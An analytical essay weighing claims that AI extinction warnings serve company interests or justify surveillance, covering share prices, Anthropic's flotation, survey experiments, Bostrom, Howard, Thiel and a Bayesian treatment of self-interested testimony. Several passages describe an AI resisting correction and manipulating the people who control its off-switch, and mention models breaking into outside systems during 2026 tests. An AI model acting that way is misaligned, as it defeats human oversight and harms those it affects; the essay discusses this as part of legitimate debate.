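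Karpf's advice is close to what the worriers want. He wants AI development to slow down, mainly through local fights over data centres, so that the country has time to rebuild a competent government. He fears that the industry, in its hurry, will make everything worse without ever producing superintelligence. He objects to a slowdown run by the industry because he expects each company to break its promises as soon as they become inconvenient.

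### Does doom sell?

AI shares fell on Monday 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. If fear of AI made AI companies more valuable, you would expect their shares to rise when the fear spreads. The table combines figures from the Los Angeles Times, The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026) and The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

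| Company | Fall reported during trading | Fall over the whole day |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (chips) | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| AMD (chips) | 5.6% | 4% |
| Micron (memory chips) | 6.7% | about 5% |
| SoftBank (part-owner of OpenAI) | up to 13.2% | 11% |

Investors sold AI suppliers in particular; a fund that tracks the wider Nasdaq market lost only 0.5 percent. An analyst at the bank Swissquote asked who would pay for the data centres if the race slowed, since the debts and leases would remain.

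Other factors could account for part of the fall. Altman had just said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, which was bad for SoftBank regardless of any fear of extinction. Chip-heavy share indexes in South Korea and Taiwan had risen by about 60 percent since January, according to The Tribune's *Global AI stocks slide as tech leaders call for a slower development* (2026), so some investors may have sold to take their profits. Borrowing costs were also at their highest in years, and the industry was relying more and more on debt.

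A more basic problem is that Amodei's essay both gave a warning and proposed a slowdown. The claim that doom sells is about the warning. A slowdown means fewer chip orders, so a chipmaker's shareholders would dislike it even if the warning had convinced them that AI was the most powerful technology in history. A better test would use days when the news was only a warning, such as 9 September, when Coxon's posts spread.

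Moreover, the shares that fell were chipmakers' shares, while the critics accuse companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which had no publicly traded shares in September. A pause might cost these companies little. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that a pause in building new models would not slow growth much, since companies could go on selling the current ones. So the fall in shares is evidence against the idea that warnings lift the whole AI industry, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they help the company that issues them.

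Public investors could first price such a company on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic offered them at $83, above the $70 to $78 first planned. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, about 17 percent above the offer price, and the company raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier flotation, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). American share indexes hit seven-month lows the same day, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Amodei did not soften his message that day. He promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing new models, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

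The flotation shows that a company can warn about catastrophe for years and still attract record sums. This weakens the argument that such warnings must be sincere because they would ruin the company's business. The founders have a financial motive to say whatever raises the share price. Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10 percent of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), so a 1 percent rise makes them about $1.5 billion richer.

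The flotation doesn't show whether the warnings raised the price. Revenue had grown thirteenfold in a year, which is reason enough to buy shares. Much of that growth came from Claude Code, a programming tool, and a programmer finds out within days whether such a tool works. One analyst told The Korea Times that some buyers may have been afraid of missing a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. Investors also cut their estimates of Anthropic's value twice before the sale, both times after ordinary financial news. The Paypers reports that in early October, three weeks after Amodei's essay, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They cut this to about $1.5 trillion or less after a briefing on its finances, and again after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November.

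Anthropic's share prospectus warns that AI could behave unpredictably and that its overseers might not keep up with it. This is poor evidence of salesmanship, because American law requires companies to tell buyers about serious risks. Now that the shares trade every day, an economist could compare their price movements with those of similar companies' shares whenever Anthropic issues a warning, and a dozen such comparisons would be better evidence than the flotation.

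### The distraction argument, step by step

Swoboda and colleagues restate the distraction argument as two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects, and the second is that, if it does, it distracts people from the harm AI causes today. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take attention away from present harm.

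| Supposed effect | Does it happen? | Is talk of extinction the cause? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes, funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT would explain both the money and the fear | Not shown; the money could support work on both kinds of risk |
| Executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Partly; many academics and politicians also speak up | Doubtful; tobacco and energy executives dominated theirs by playing risks down | Possibly, but companies resist regulation anyway |
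| Companies steer debate towards the future | Little evidence; Google withdrew an image generator over biased and inaccurate pictures | Doubtful; OpenAI allegedly used contracts to stop staff from reporting risks | Yes, if they also play down present harm |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | Little evidence; California passed laws on deepfakes | Doubtful; its governor vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

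The distraction argument is weakest in the middle column. The critics can point to rising investment and powerful executives, but they rarely show that talk of extinction affected either. Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention to one risk always takes attention away from another. A frightening story about AI may make people more curious about everything else AI does.

The reconstruction makes the critics' task look harder than it is, because just one of the four effects would be enough if it were large. The point about OpenAI's contracts also proves little, since a company can silence its staff and still let its chief executive talk about extinction on television. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might help with present harm but do nothing about extinction. They also accept that the British government's AI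 Safety Summit in 2023 emphasised existential risk, but reply that an international meeting should deal with global problems. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so readers who discount Andreessen's views because of his investments should treat this paper the same way.

Much of the disagreement comes from an earlier one about how likely AI is to escape human control, which Bristow and colleagues suggest is the main difference between the two camps. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will regard any time ministers spend on it as wasted. For that person, the distraction argument is nearly true by definition, and evidence about whether the risk drew attention away from present harms won't change much.

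### What frightening headlines do to readers

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether fear of extinction makes ordinary people care less about present harm. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), describes three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

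Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the subject matter would differ between the groups' texts. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

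The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the large number of tests. Researchers usually want this to be below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
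| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
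| Seriousness of immediate harm | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. If the distraction argument were right about individuals, the ratings for immediate harm should have dropped, but in most rows they rose slightly or hardly changed. The exception was a 0.42-point drop in how serious people thought immediate harm would be. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and a critic could reasonably have cited it, but it disappeared in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, people in every group, including those who had just read about extinction, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

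The title of the paper claims more than the experiments can show. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could give high marks to all of them. A parliamentary committee with limited time or a foundation with a fixed budget can't give every risk high priority. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following years of news coverage. Hoes herself was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, where she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far when it treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, more accurately says that they count against distraction in individuals but leave open who sets institutions'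 agendas and what gets money and regulators' attention.

Talk of extinction may be a poor way to distract the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns built around existential risk have failed to produce lasting public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more in response to messages about jobs, relationships and mental health. This agrees with the critical scholars' view of which harms matter to the public, but makes it harder to believe that talk of extinction has distracted people from those harms.

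### Laws and research

There is less evidence about institutions. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, issued at the height of the first wave of extinction talk, dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. Trump revoked it in January 2025 because he thought it held American AI back, a reason unrelated to extinction. AI Now itself attributes much of the stall in regulation to the race with China and the industry's claim that rules prevent innovation. Both look like more effective distractions than fear of extinction, and AI companies could use them without frightening anyone.

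*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences for words connected with different harms. The number of papers on AI safety rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025. False information, and discrimination and hate speech, remained the main topics throughout, well ahead of misuse by criminals or terrorists. Research on bias therefore did not collapse when the risk of extinction became widely known. In AI companies' technical documents, however, weapons and cyberattacks have received more attention over the last two years.

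Chalkidis and Søgaard found a present harm that researchers neglect. Of roughly 18,000 papers in 2025, only 10 dealt with threats to people's thinking and mental health, such as addiction to chatbots or the loss of skills through relying on them. They suggest five reasons for this, none of which is fear of extinction. The reasons include that the law doesn't require companies to work on these problems, that such harm is hard to measure, and that academics follow the industry's lead. The last reason is consistent with Bender and AI Now's argument.

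Their count leaves out research on keeping control of advanced AI, so it can't show whether that work has grown at the expense of anything else. It also leaves out labour and the environment, two of the subjects the critical scholars care about most. To find out whether work on extinction has taken money from those two subjects, someone would have to follow individual funders for several years and see which grants they stopped making when they began to fund it.

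## The case that fear of extinction justifies surveillance and central power

Other critics worry more about what governments might do with fear of extinction than about which companies profit from it. If AI could kill everyone, they argue, almost any measure against it seems justified. AI is software, and a government that wants to stop people from building or running software has to watch their computers. Governments also tend to keep the powers they take in an emergency. So even if nobody intends it, the fear could leave behind a state, or a world authority, that knows what everyone does on a computer.

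The argument starts with expected harm. Suppose a measure requires a sacrifice of size C and lowers the chance of a disaster by Δp, and the disaster would do harm H. The measure is worth taking if Δp × H is greater than C. If H is unlimited, even a tiny Δp justifies any sacrifice, including everybody's privacy. But a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also be an existential catastrophe. If the measure raises the chance of such a tyranny by q, and the two outcomes are about equally bad, it is worth taking only if Δp is greater than q. Someone who takes extinction very seriously can therefore still reject a surveillance state.

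### Bostrom's vulnerable world

These critics usually cite *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the research would have failed, because other scientists would have made the same discovery, and a government can't confiscate all the glass in the world.

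His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation if they could. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

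Bostrom concludes that only two remedies would work against most black balls. One is "preventive policing" good enough to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit such an act whatever the penalty, which would be more than 8,000 people today. The other remedy is global governance strong enough to hold states to an agreement when their security is at stake.

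He illustrates what the policing might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI software examines the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone. Bostrom estimates that such a system could monitor everyone in the world for $140 a person per year, which is less than 1 percent of world output. He adds that it would take years to build, so a government that waited for the danger to appear might be too late.

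The paper stops short of a recommendation, although this passage sounds like one when quoted alone. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers "no judgment" on whether the arguments for surveillance and global governance outweigh those against. He warns that a system built for emergencies would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and that a world government with a bad ideology might permanently end political progress. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories.

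Still, the critics have some basis for the connection. Bostrom counts the hypothesis as a reason to strengthen surveillance and says that some risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe.

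Whether Bostrom's case for monitoring individuals applies to AI depends largely on how common the necessary materials and equipment are. His case concerns weapons that anyone could make from readily available things. Where a technology needs rare materials or equipment, he thinks restricting access to them can work well.

### What it takes to limit software

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research and teaching group fast.ai, argues that AI's ingredients are already everywhere. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models, with either an authority to enforce them or a system of licences. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

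Howard points out that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be used for harm, so the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model inside a company and sell a narrow service based on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. But the people inside the company, who can use and change the full model, then have far more power than anyone outside. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, everyone who wants power will try to buy, build or steal a full model. Howard writes that a board that decided who could build such models might be the most powerful group in the world.

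Howard then asks how anyone would enforce the limits. The chips that train AI also run computer games, and in 2023 gamers owned more computing power than AI developers did. Volunteers could train a model together by linking their machines over the internet, as volunteers already do for scientific projects. To stop them, a government would have to monitor personal computers. Howard quotes Yo Shavit, a policy researcher who has worked out how chips could help inspectors verify limits on AI training. Shavit himself calls policing people's own computers this way "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

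Howard's argument, unlike Andreessen's, doesn't depend on the danger being imaginary. He says the proposed rules will do little damage if AI stalls, but he worries about what happens if it becomes as powerful as its makers predict. A few weeks earlier, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it.

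The gap between gamers and AI companies has changed since then. Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $100 million, a small fraction of what the leading companies were spending on infrastructure by 2025. A network of volunteers would have to compete with those companies using home internet connections. For now, a government that wants to know who is training a frontier model can look for enormous data centres without monitoring people at home.

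Howard also claims that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That is hard to maintain after the 2026 security tests, in which models broke into outside systems during development. He would rather regulate risky uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect dangerous equipment such as machines that print DNA. In his later guide, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), he distinguishes releasing a model from deploying it in a product, and points out that rules on release would spare the big companies, which rarely release their main models.

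### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, makes the same case in religious terms. He gave four lectures on the Antichrist in 2025, and Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes the recordings. Thiel says the Antichrist of the 21st century is a "Luddite who wants to stop all science". He calls Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg the Antichrist's "legionnaires" because, in his view, they argue for a world government that would stop science.

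Thiel gave the reasoning in a 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution. In two novels from the early 1900s, the Antichrist takes over the world, but neither gives a convincing reason why people would let him. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons supplied one, because people frightened enough of Armageddon will submit to anyone who promises "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul. He says a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere" to stop everyone from programming dangerous AI.

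Without the theology, this is mostly a familiar argument about unchecked power. People who dislike their government can sometimes move abroad, but nobody could leave a world state, so Thiel expects it would charge very high taxes. In the lectures he says parts of the system already exist, citing tax treaties, sanctions and the financial surveillance that expanded under the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks.

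Thiel is less reliable on Bostrom. He tells the interviewer that Bostrom's solution includes forcing people "to not have too diverse a set of views". In his paper, Bostrom discusses changing people's motives so that fewer want to destroy things, but he concludes that this would give very partial protection at best. Thiel also says that because nobody else worries about world government, people should worry about it more than about Armageddon. Bostrom discusses that danger too, and the number of people who worry about a risk is not a measure of its size.

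Thiel and Sam Wolfe published a second essay on the subject in the religious journal *First Things* in July 2026. They describe the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who talks about safety and ethics and uses existential risk to justify sweeping authority. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, replies that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel, whose company Palantir sells surveillance technology and benefits when governments don't restrict it. Lichtenberg objects that the theory ends the discussion, because nobody can debate the details of a rule with someone they consider a servant of the Antichrist, though he doesn't accuse Thiel of insincerity. This is a serious problem for an argument that depends on details, such as which computers a rule would require someone to watch.

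### Covid and emergency powers

People who argue that governments keep emergency powers usually cite the pandemic. Michael Lind (2026) makes the comparison in his headline, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, and warns against rushed regulation. He says that AI is only a tool with different applications in medicine, commerce or defence, that there is no "one" AI to regulate, and that existing law, with some changes, can deal with each application. He notes that Trump and Lina Khan, who enforced competition law under Biden, both took roughly this position in September.

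In *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, Roger Bate writes that he used to expect AI to follow the pattern of railways and electricity, which caused exaggerated fears that later faded. During the Covid pandemic, he says, officials relied on worst-case models, treated dissent as a moral failing and rarely admitted mistakes. He concludes from this that institutions reward overconfidence and seldom give up extraordinary powers willingly. The Dossier, a newsletter, says the label "safety" can be stretched from preventing real harm to deciding which opinions an AI model may express, though it accepts that most people who warn about AI are sincere.

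Covid lockdowns, school closures and vaccine passes ended in nearly every democracy, most of them within about two years. The financial surveillance that Thiel complains about has lasted much longer. One likely reason is that lockdowns disrupt daily life, so voters demand an end to them, whereas most people never notice that their bank reports a transaction. Most people wouldn't notice monitoring of chips or data centres either, so the critics are right to ask how it would end.

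An essay in New Humanist suggests judging a law by whether elected representatives consented to it, whether people can challenge decisions under it, whether it is proportionate and whether it can be undone. The European Union's AI Act does fairly well on the first three tests. It is weaker on the fourth, because it requires periodic reviews but has no firm expiry date. Adding one would be a simple answer to Bate's complaint, since a government would then have to win a new vote to keep its powers.

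### The argument in Washington

In 2024 Marc Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that members of the Biden administration had described central control of AI as their plan in meetings with him. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*, he recalled them saying that there would be two or three AI companies, that the government would control them, and that nobody should bother to found a start-up. He said that a meeting like that makes you "go endorse Donald Trump".

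Sam Altman disputed Andreessen's account, according to All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*. Altman's company, OpenAI, would presumably have been among the two or three companies. He said that OpenAI had met officials together with other companies, but that the meetings were not as Andreessen described. Andreessen's account is one participant's memory of private conversations, and the administration's public measures were much milder than what he described.

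Vice President JD Vance had taken up the argument by September 2026. In the podcast interview covered in The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation*, he mocked AI executives who say they have built Frankenstein and want "a one-world governance structure" to deal with it. He told them to stop building it or give other companies the tools to defend themselves. He also said everyone he knew described Amodei as "very earnest", and that Amodei's concern was "not about regulatory capture". So Vance's suspicion of a "Trojan horse" was about where the proposals would lead and didn't depend on Amodei lying.

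According to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, Amodei had proposed independent evaluators with deep access to the leading laboratories, shared standards among companies, and international cooperation on especially dangerous capabilities. These proposals fall far short of world government. International cooperation can mean a treaty between states that remain sovereign, like the treaties that limit nuclear weapons.

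Basu reports that Trump, in the posts where he called the danger a hoax, wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Five days later, in a post that Lind quotes, he announced an "AI Force" and an "AI Czar" to "watch over" the industry, while relying on existing law to catch wrongdoers. If the objection to AI regulation is that it gives too much power to too few people, leaving the decisions to one president is no improvement. Courts can at least interpret a statute, and legislatures can repeal it.

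In November Trump moved closer to the people he had mocked. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that after talks with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The Chinese account of the talks said AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released afterwards mentioned this. The two presidents had begun to discuss limits on AI for the whole world without giving legislatures or courts anything in writing to examine.

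### Central power without new rules

A government can also use AI to gain power without a law on extinction. In 2024 Anthropic signed a contract that let the US military use its model Claude for classified work. The contract restricted mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and kill targets without human involvement. In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, says the Trump administration expanded the contract in 2025 with basically the same restrictions. That autumn an official at the Department of War, the administration's name for the defence department, decided the restrictions were too strict and tried to renegotiate. Anthropic gave way on some points but kept the limits on surveillance and weapons.

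The department could have ended the contract, but instead it declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The government usually reserves that label for firms such as China's Huawei, according to Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Ball. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to impose its terms of service on the military in place of the Constitution. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media group, linked the dispute to Andreessen's earlier warning about a government that wants to control AI companies.

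The comparison fits, but it doesn't support the case against rules. The administration that put this pressure on Anthropic also dismissed extinction as a hoax and wanted fewer limits on surveillance. AI makes mass surveillance cheaper because software can read messages and watch video that would otherwise take thousands of officers, as in Bostrom's Panopticon. No law prohibited such surveillance, so the main obstacle in this case was a clause in one company's contract. People who fear a surveillance state therefore have reason to want AI rules that bind the government.

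Trump's side can fairly reply that an elected government may refuse to let a private company decide what the military can do. But that is an argument for Congress to write the limits into law, which neither a contract nor a post by the president can replace.

### What three proposals would have to watch

Proposals to regulate AI differ widely in how much monitoring they would require. Howard supports disclosure rules, which work like nutrition labels, and the European AI Act contains some. The *Frontier AI Regulation* white paper suggested licences. Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, has proposed worldwide limits on computing for AI, with airstrikes on unauthorised data centres if necessary.

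| Proposal | Whom the authorities would watch | What they would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies that offer AI models or use them in sensitive places | Documents about how a model was built and where it is in use |
| Licences for frontier models | The few companies able to train them | Test results, security measures and the models themselves, plus enough data on large computing centres to find unlicensed training |
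| Worldwide limit on training | Every country, and every owner of a large stock of chips | Chip sales, data centres and power use everywhere, through inspectors or spies |

Disclosure requires no more surveillance than filing a tax return. Licensing, like Amodei's plan for evaluators, would put inspectors inside a handful of companies. The main danger to ordinary people's privacy is that AI companies store their customers' conversations, and a carefully written law would stop inspectors from reading them. Only the worldwide limit needs anything like a global authority, and even that authority would begin with data centres and chip factories. When Howard claims that licensing can only work if someone watches all computers, he treats licensing as if it were the worldwide limit, and then assumes that the limit would be as hard as possible to enforce.

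That hardest case may still arrive, because better chips and methods keep making models cheaper to train. To use invented numbers, a dangerous model might cost $1 billion to train this year, and that cost might fall by two-thirds every year.

| Years from now | Cost of training the same model |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion |
| 3 | $37 million |
| 5 | $4.1 million |
| 7 | $460,000 |

At first inspectors would need to watch a few companies. After five years they would also have to watch many universities and criminal gangs, and after seven a great many small businesses. A limit on training would either lapse or spread to more and more computers. This is a better argument than the one about gamers, and Bostrom accepts something like it when he says that partial measures may give only temporary protection. Supporters of such measures would have to use the time to build defences, such as more secure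 software and faster detection of new diseases, so that the limit could lapse safely.

The problem arises sooner when a frontier model's weights are published, because training the model takes a data centre but people can run the finished model on far less equipment. If such a model turned out to help people make biological weapons, a government that wanted to stop its use would have to search private computers, which is the outcome Howard and Thiel fear most. American officials had a milder version of this problem when they tried to control encryption software in the 1990s.

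A government could demand that power much more easily after a catastrophe than after a warning. Bostrom expects that if terrorists destroyed a few great cities with easily made bombs, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He suggests that building a limited system with safeguards in calm times might therefore lower the risk of totalitarianism. That depends on the safeguards surviving the first frightened government that inherits the system, and Bostrom leaves open how likely that is.

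## The reply: a warning can be self-interested and true

People who take the danger of AI seriously can accept much of the claim that warnings about it are self-interested. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), the two companies used the attention from Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 to present themselves as the cautious firms in the market, just as they needed new capital. But a company can profit from a true warning, as smoke alarm makers do when they warn about house fires. People were also warning about AI decades before anyone had an AI company to promote.

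### Before there was an industry

In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing supposed that machines would learn to think and would soon outstrip people. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), warned in *Science* in 1960 that if we use a machine that acts too fast for people to interfere, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

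I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and so on. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good wanted to build it, and his article opens by claiming that human survival depends on doing so early. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that by 1998 Good thought "extinction" might be a better word there than "survival".

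These ideas still make up most of the argument, which Swoboda and colleagues set out in steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a machine may pursue something slightly different. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then couldn't eat. A capable machine is more likely to reach its goal, whatever that is, if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so it has a reason to resist correction. If it can also improve itself, it may become far more capable than the people trying to correct it.

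Critics have answers to each step. The psychologist Steven Pinker says the way to deal with an all-powerful doomsday computer is simple: "don't build one." Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off, though he later came to see AI as an existential risk, mainly through misuse. Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would want to keep people alive because it would need them to supply its electricity and chips. Swoboda and colleagues doubt any safeguard that takes effect only after such a machine is built, since the machine could probably manipulate the people who control the switch. Pinker's answer avoids this problem, but the most worried people also recommend it, and several companies are trying to build such a machine.

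The claim that fear of AI serves regulation and control is partly a claim about where the fear came from. Turing, Wiener and Good voiced that fear decades ago, and they were not trying to protect companies from competition. The fear can still be mistaken, however old it is.

### Arguments and testimony

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by its source instead of by the evidence for it. Suppose a roofer who wants to sell you a new roof tells you that yours leaks. If you find the attic floor wet, his motive no longer matters. It matters a good deal if you can't get into the attic and have only his word.

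The strength of the Midas argument doesn't depend on who makes it. But when someone at an AI company describes what unreleased models can do, or how worried the staff are, the public mostly has to take that person's word, so the person's motive matters. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how much.

Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance the danger is real. In 1,000 worlds like ours, it would be real in 100. A company warns 90 percent of the time when the danger is real, but because warnings are good for business, it also warns 60 percent of the time when there is no danger. It would issue 90 true warnings and 540 false ones, so its warning should raise your estimate to 90 out of 630, or about 14 percent. A source with nothing to gain might warn just as often when the danger is real, but only 10 percent of the time when there is none. It would issue 90 true warnings and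 90 false ones, so its warning should raise your estimate to 50 percent.

The same method works for people who say there is nothing to fear.

| What you hear | Chance of hearing it if the danger is real | Chance of hearing it if there is no danger | Your belief in the danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning from someone who gains by warning | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| A warning from someone with nothing to gain | 90% | 10% | 50% |
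| A dismissal from someone who gains by dismissing | 60% | 90% | 7% |
| A dismissal from someone with nothing to gain | 10% | 90% | 1% |
| A warning from someone who gains by dismissing | 40% | 10% | 31% |

A motive can make a warning useless as evidence. Suppose you put the chance of danger from AI at 10 percent, and the company would warn you 90 percent of the time whether or not the danger was real. Your estimate should stay at 10 percent after the warning. It should fall only if the company were more likely to warn when there was no danger, and the accusers rarely claim that. So proof that Amodei profits from fear would be a reason to ignore him, but not a reason to think AI is safe.

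It also matters whether the sources are independent. Five self-interested sources of the first kind, each judging separately, would together raise your belief from 10 to about 46 percent. If four of them only repeat the fifth, your belief rises to just 14 percent, as it would with one source. Karpf's complaint that people in AI safety have talked one another into their conclusions matters because it implies that their warnings are not independent.

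The numbers are hard to choose because nobody knows how often Anthropic would warn about AI if it weren't dangerous. People will choose according to what they already think of the company, from 10 percent if they admire it to 90 percent if they distrust it.

### Witnesses who paid for it

Coxon had less to gain than Amodei. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Ten weeks later the company went public, and nearly 600 employees made more than $100 million each, by an estimate in Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026). A recent recruit would presumably have made much less. Coxon also still had a stake in the industry, because he owned shares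 in OpenAI, his previous employer.

His main claim was that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had spent three years at the two companies, so he was well placed to know this. His resignation is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but much weaker evidence about how likely extinction is. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

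The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that this was his personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that other serious researchers give far lower figures. The estimate is not based on measurement and cannot be checked against past cases. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he also said the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence.

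Hubinger's other remark may be better evidence. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He is in charge of that work, so he knows whether a plan exists, and a company about to sell shares would normally prefer its staff to keep quiet about the lack of one. A cynic could still reply that admitting to an unsolved problem makes Anthropic look honest.

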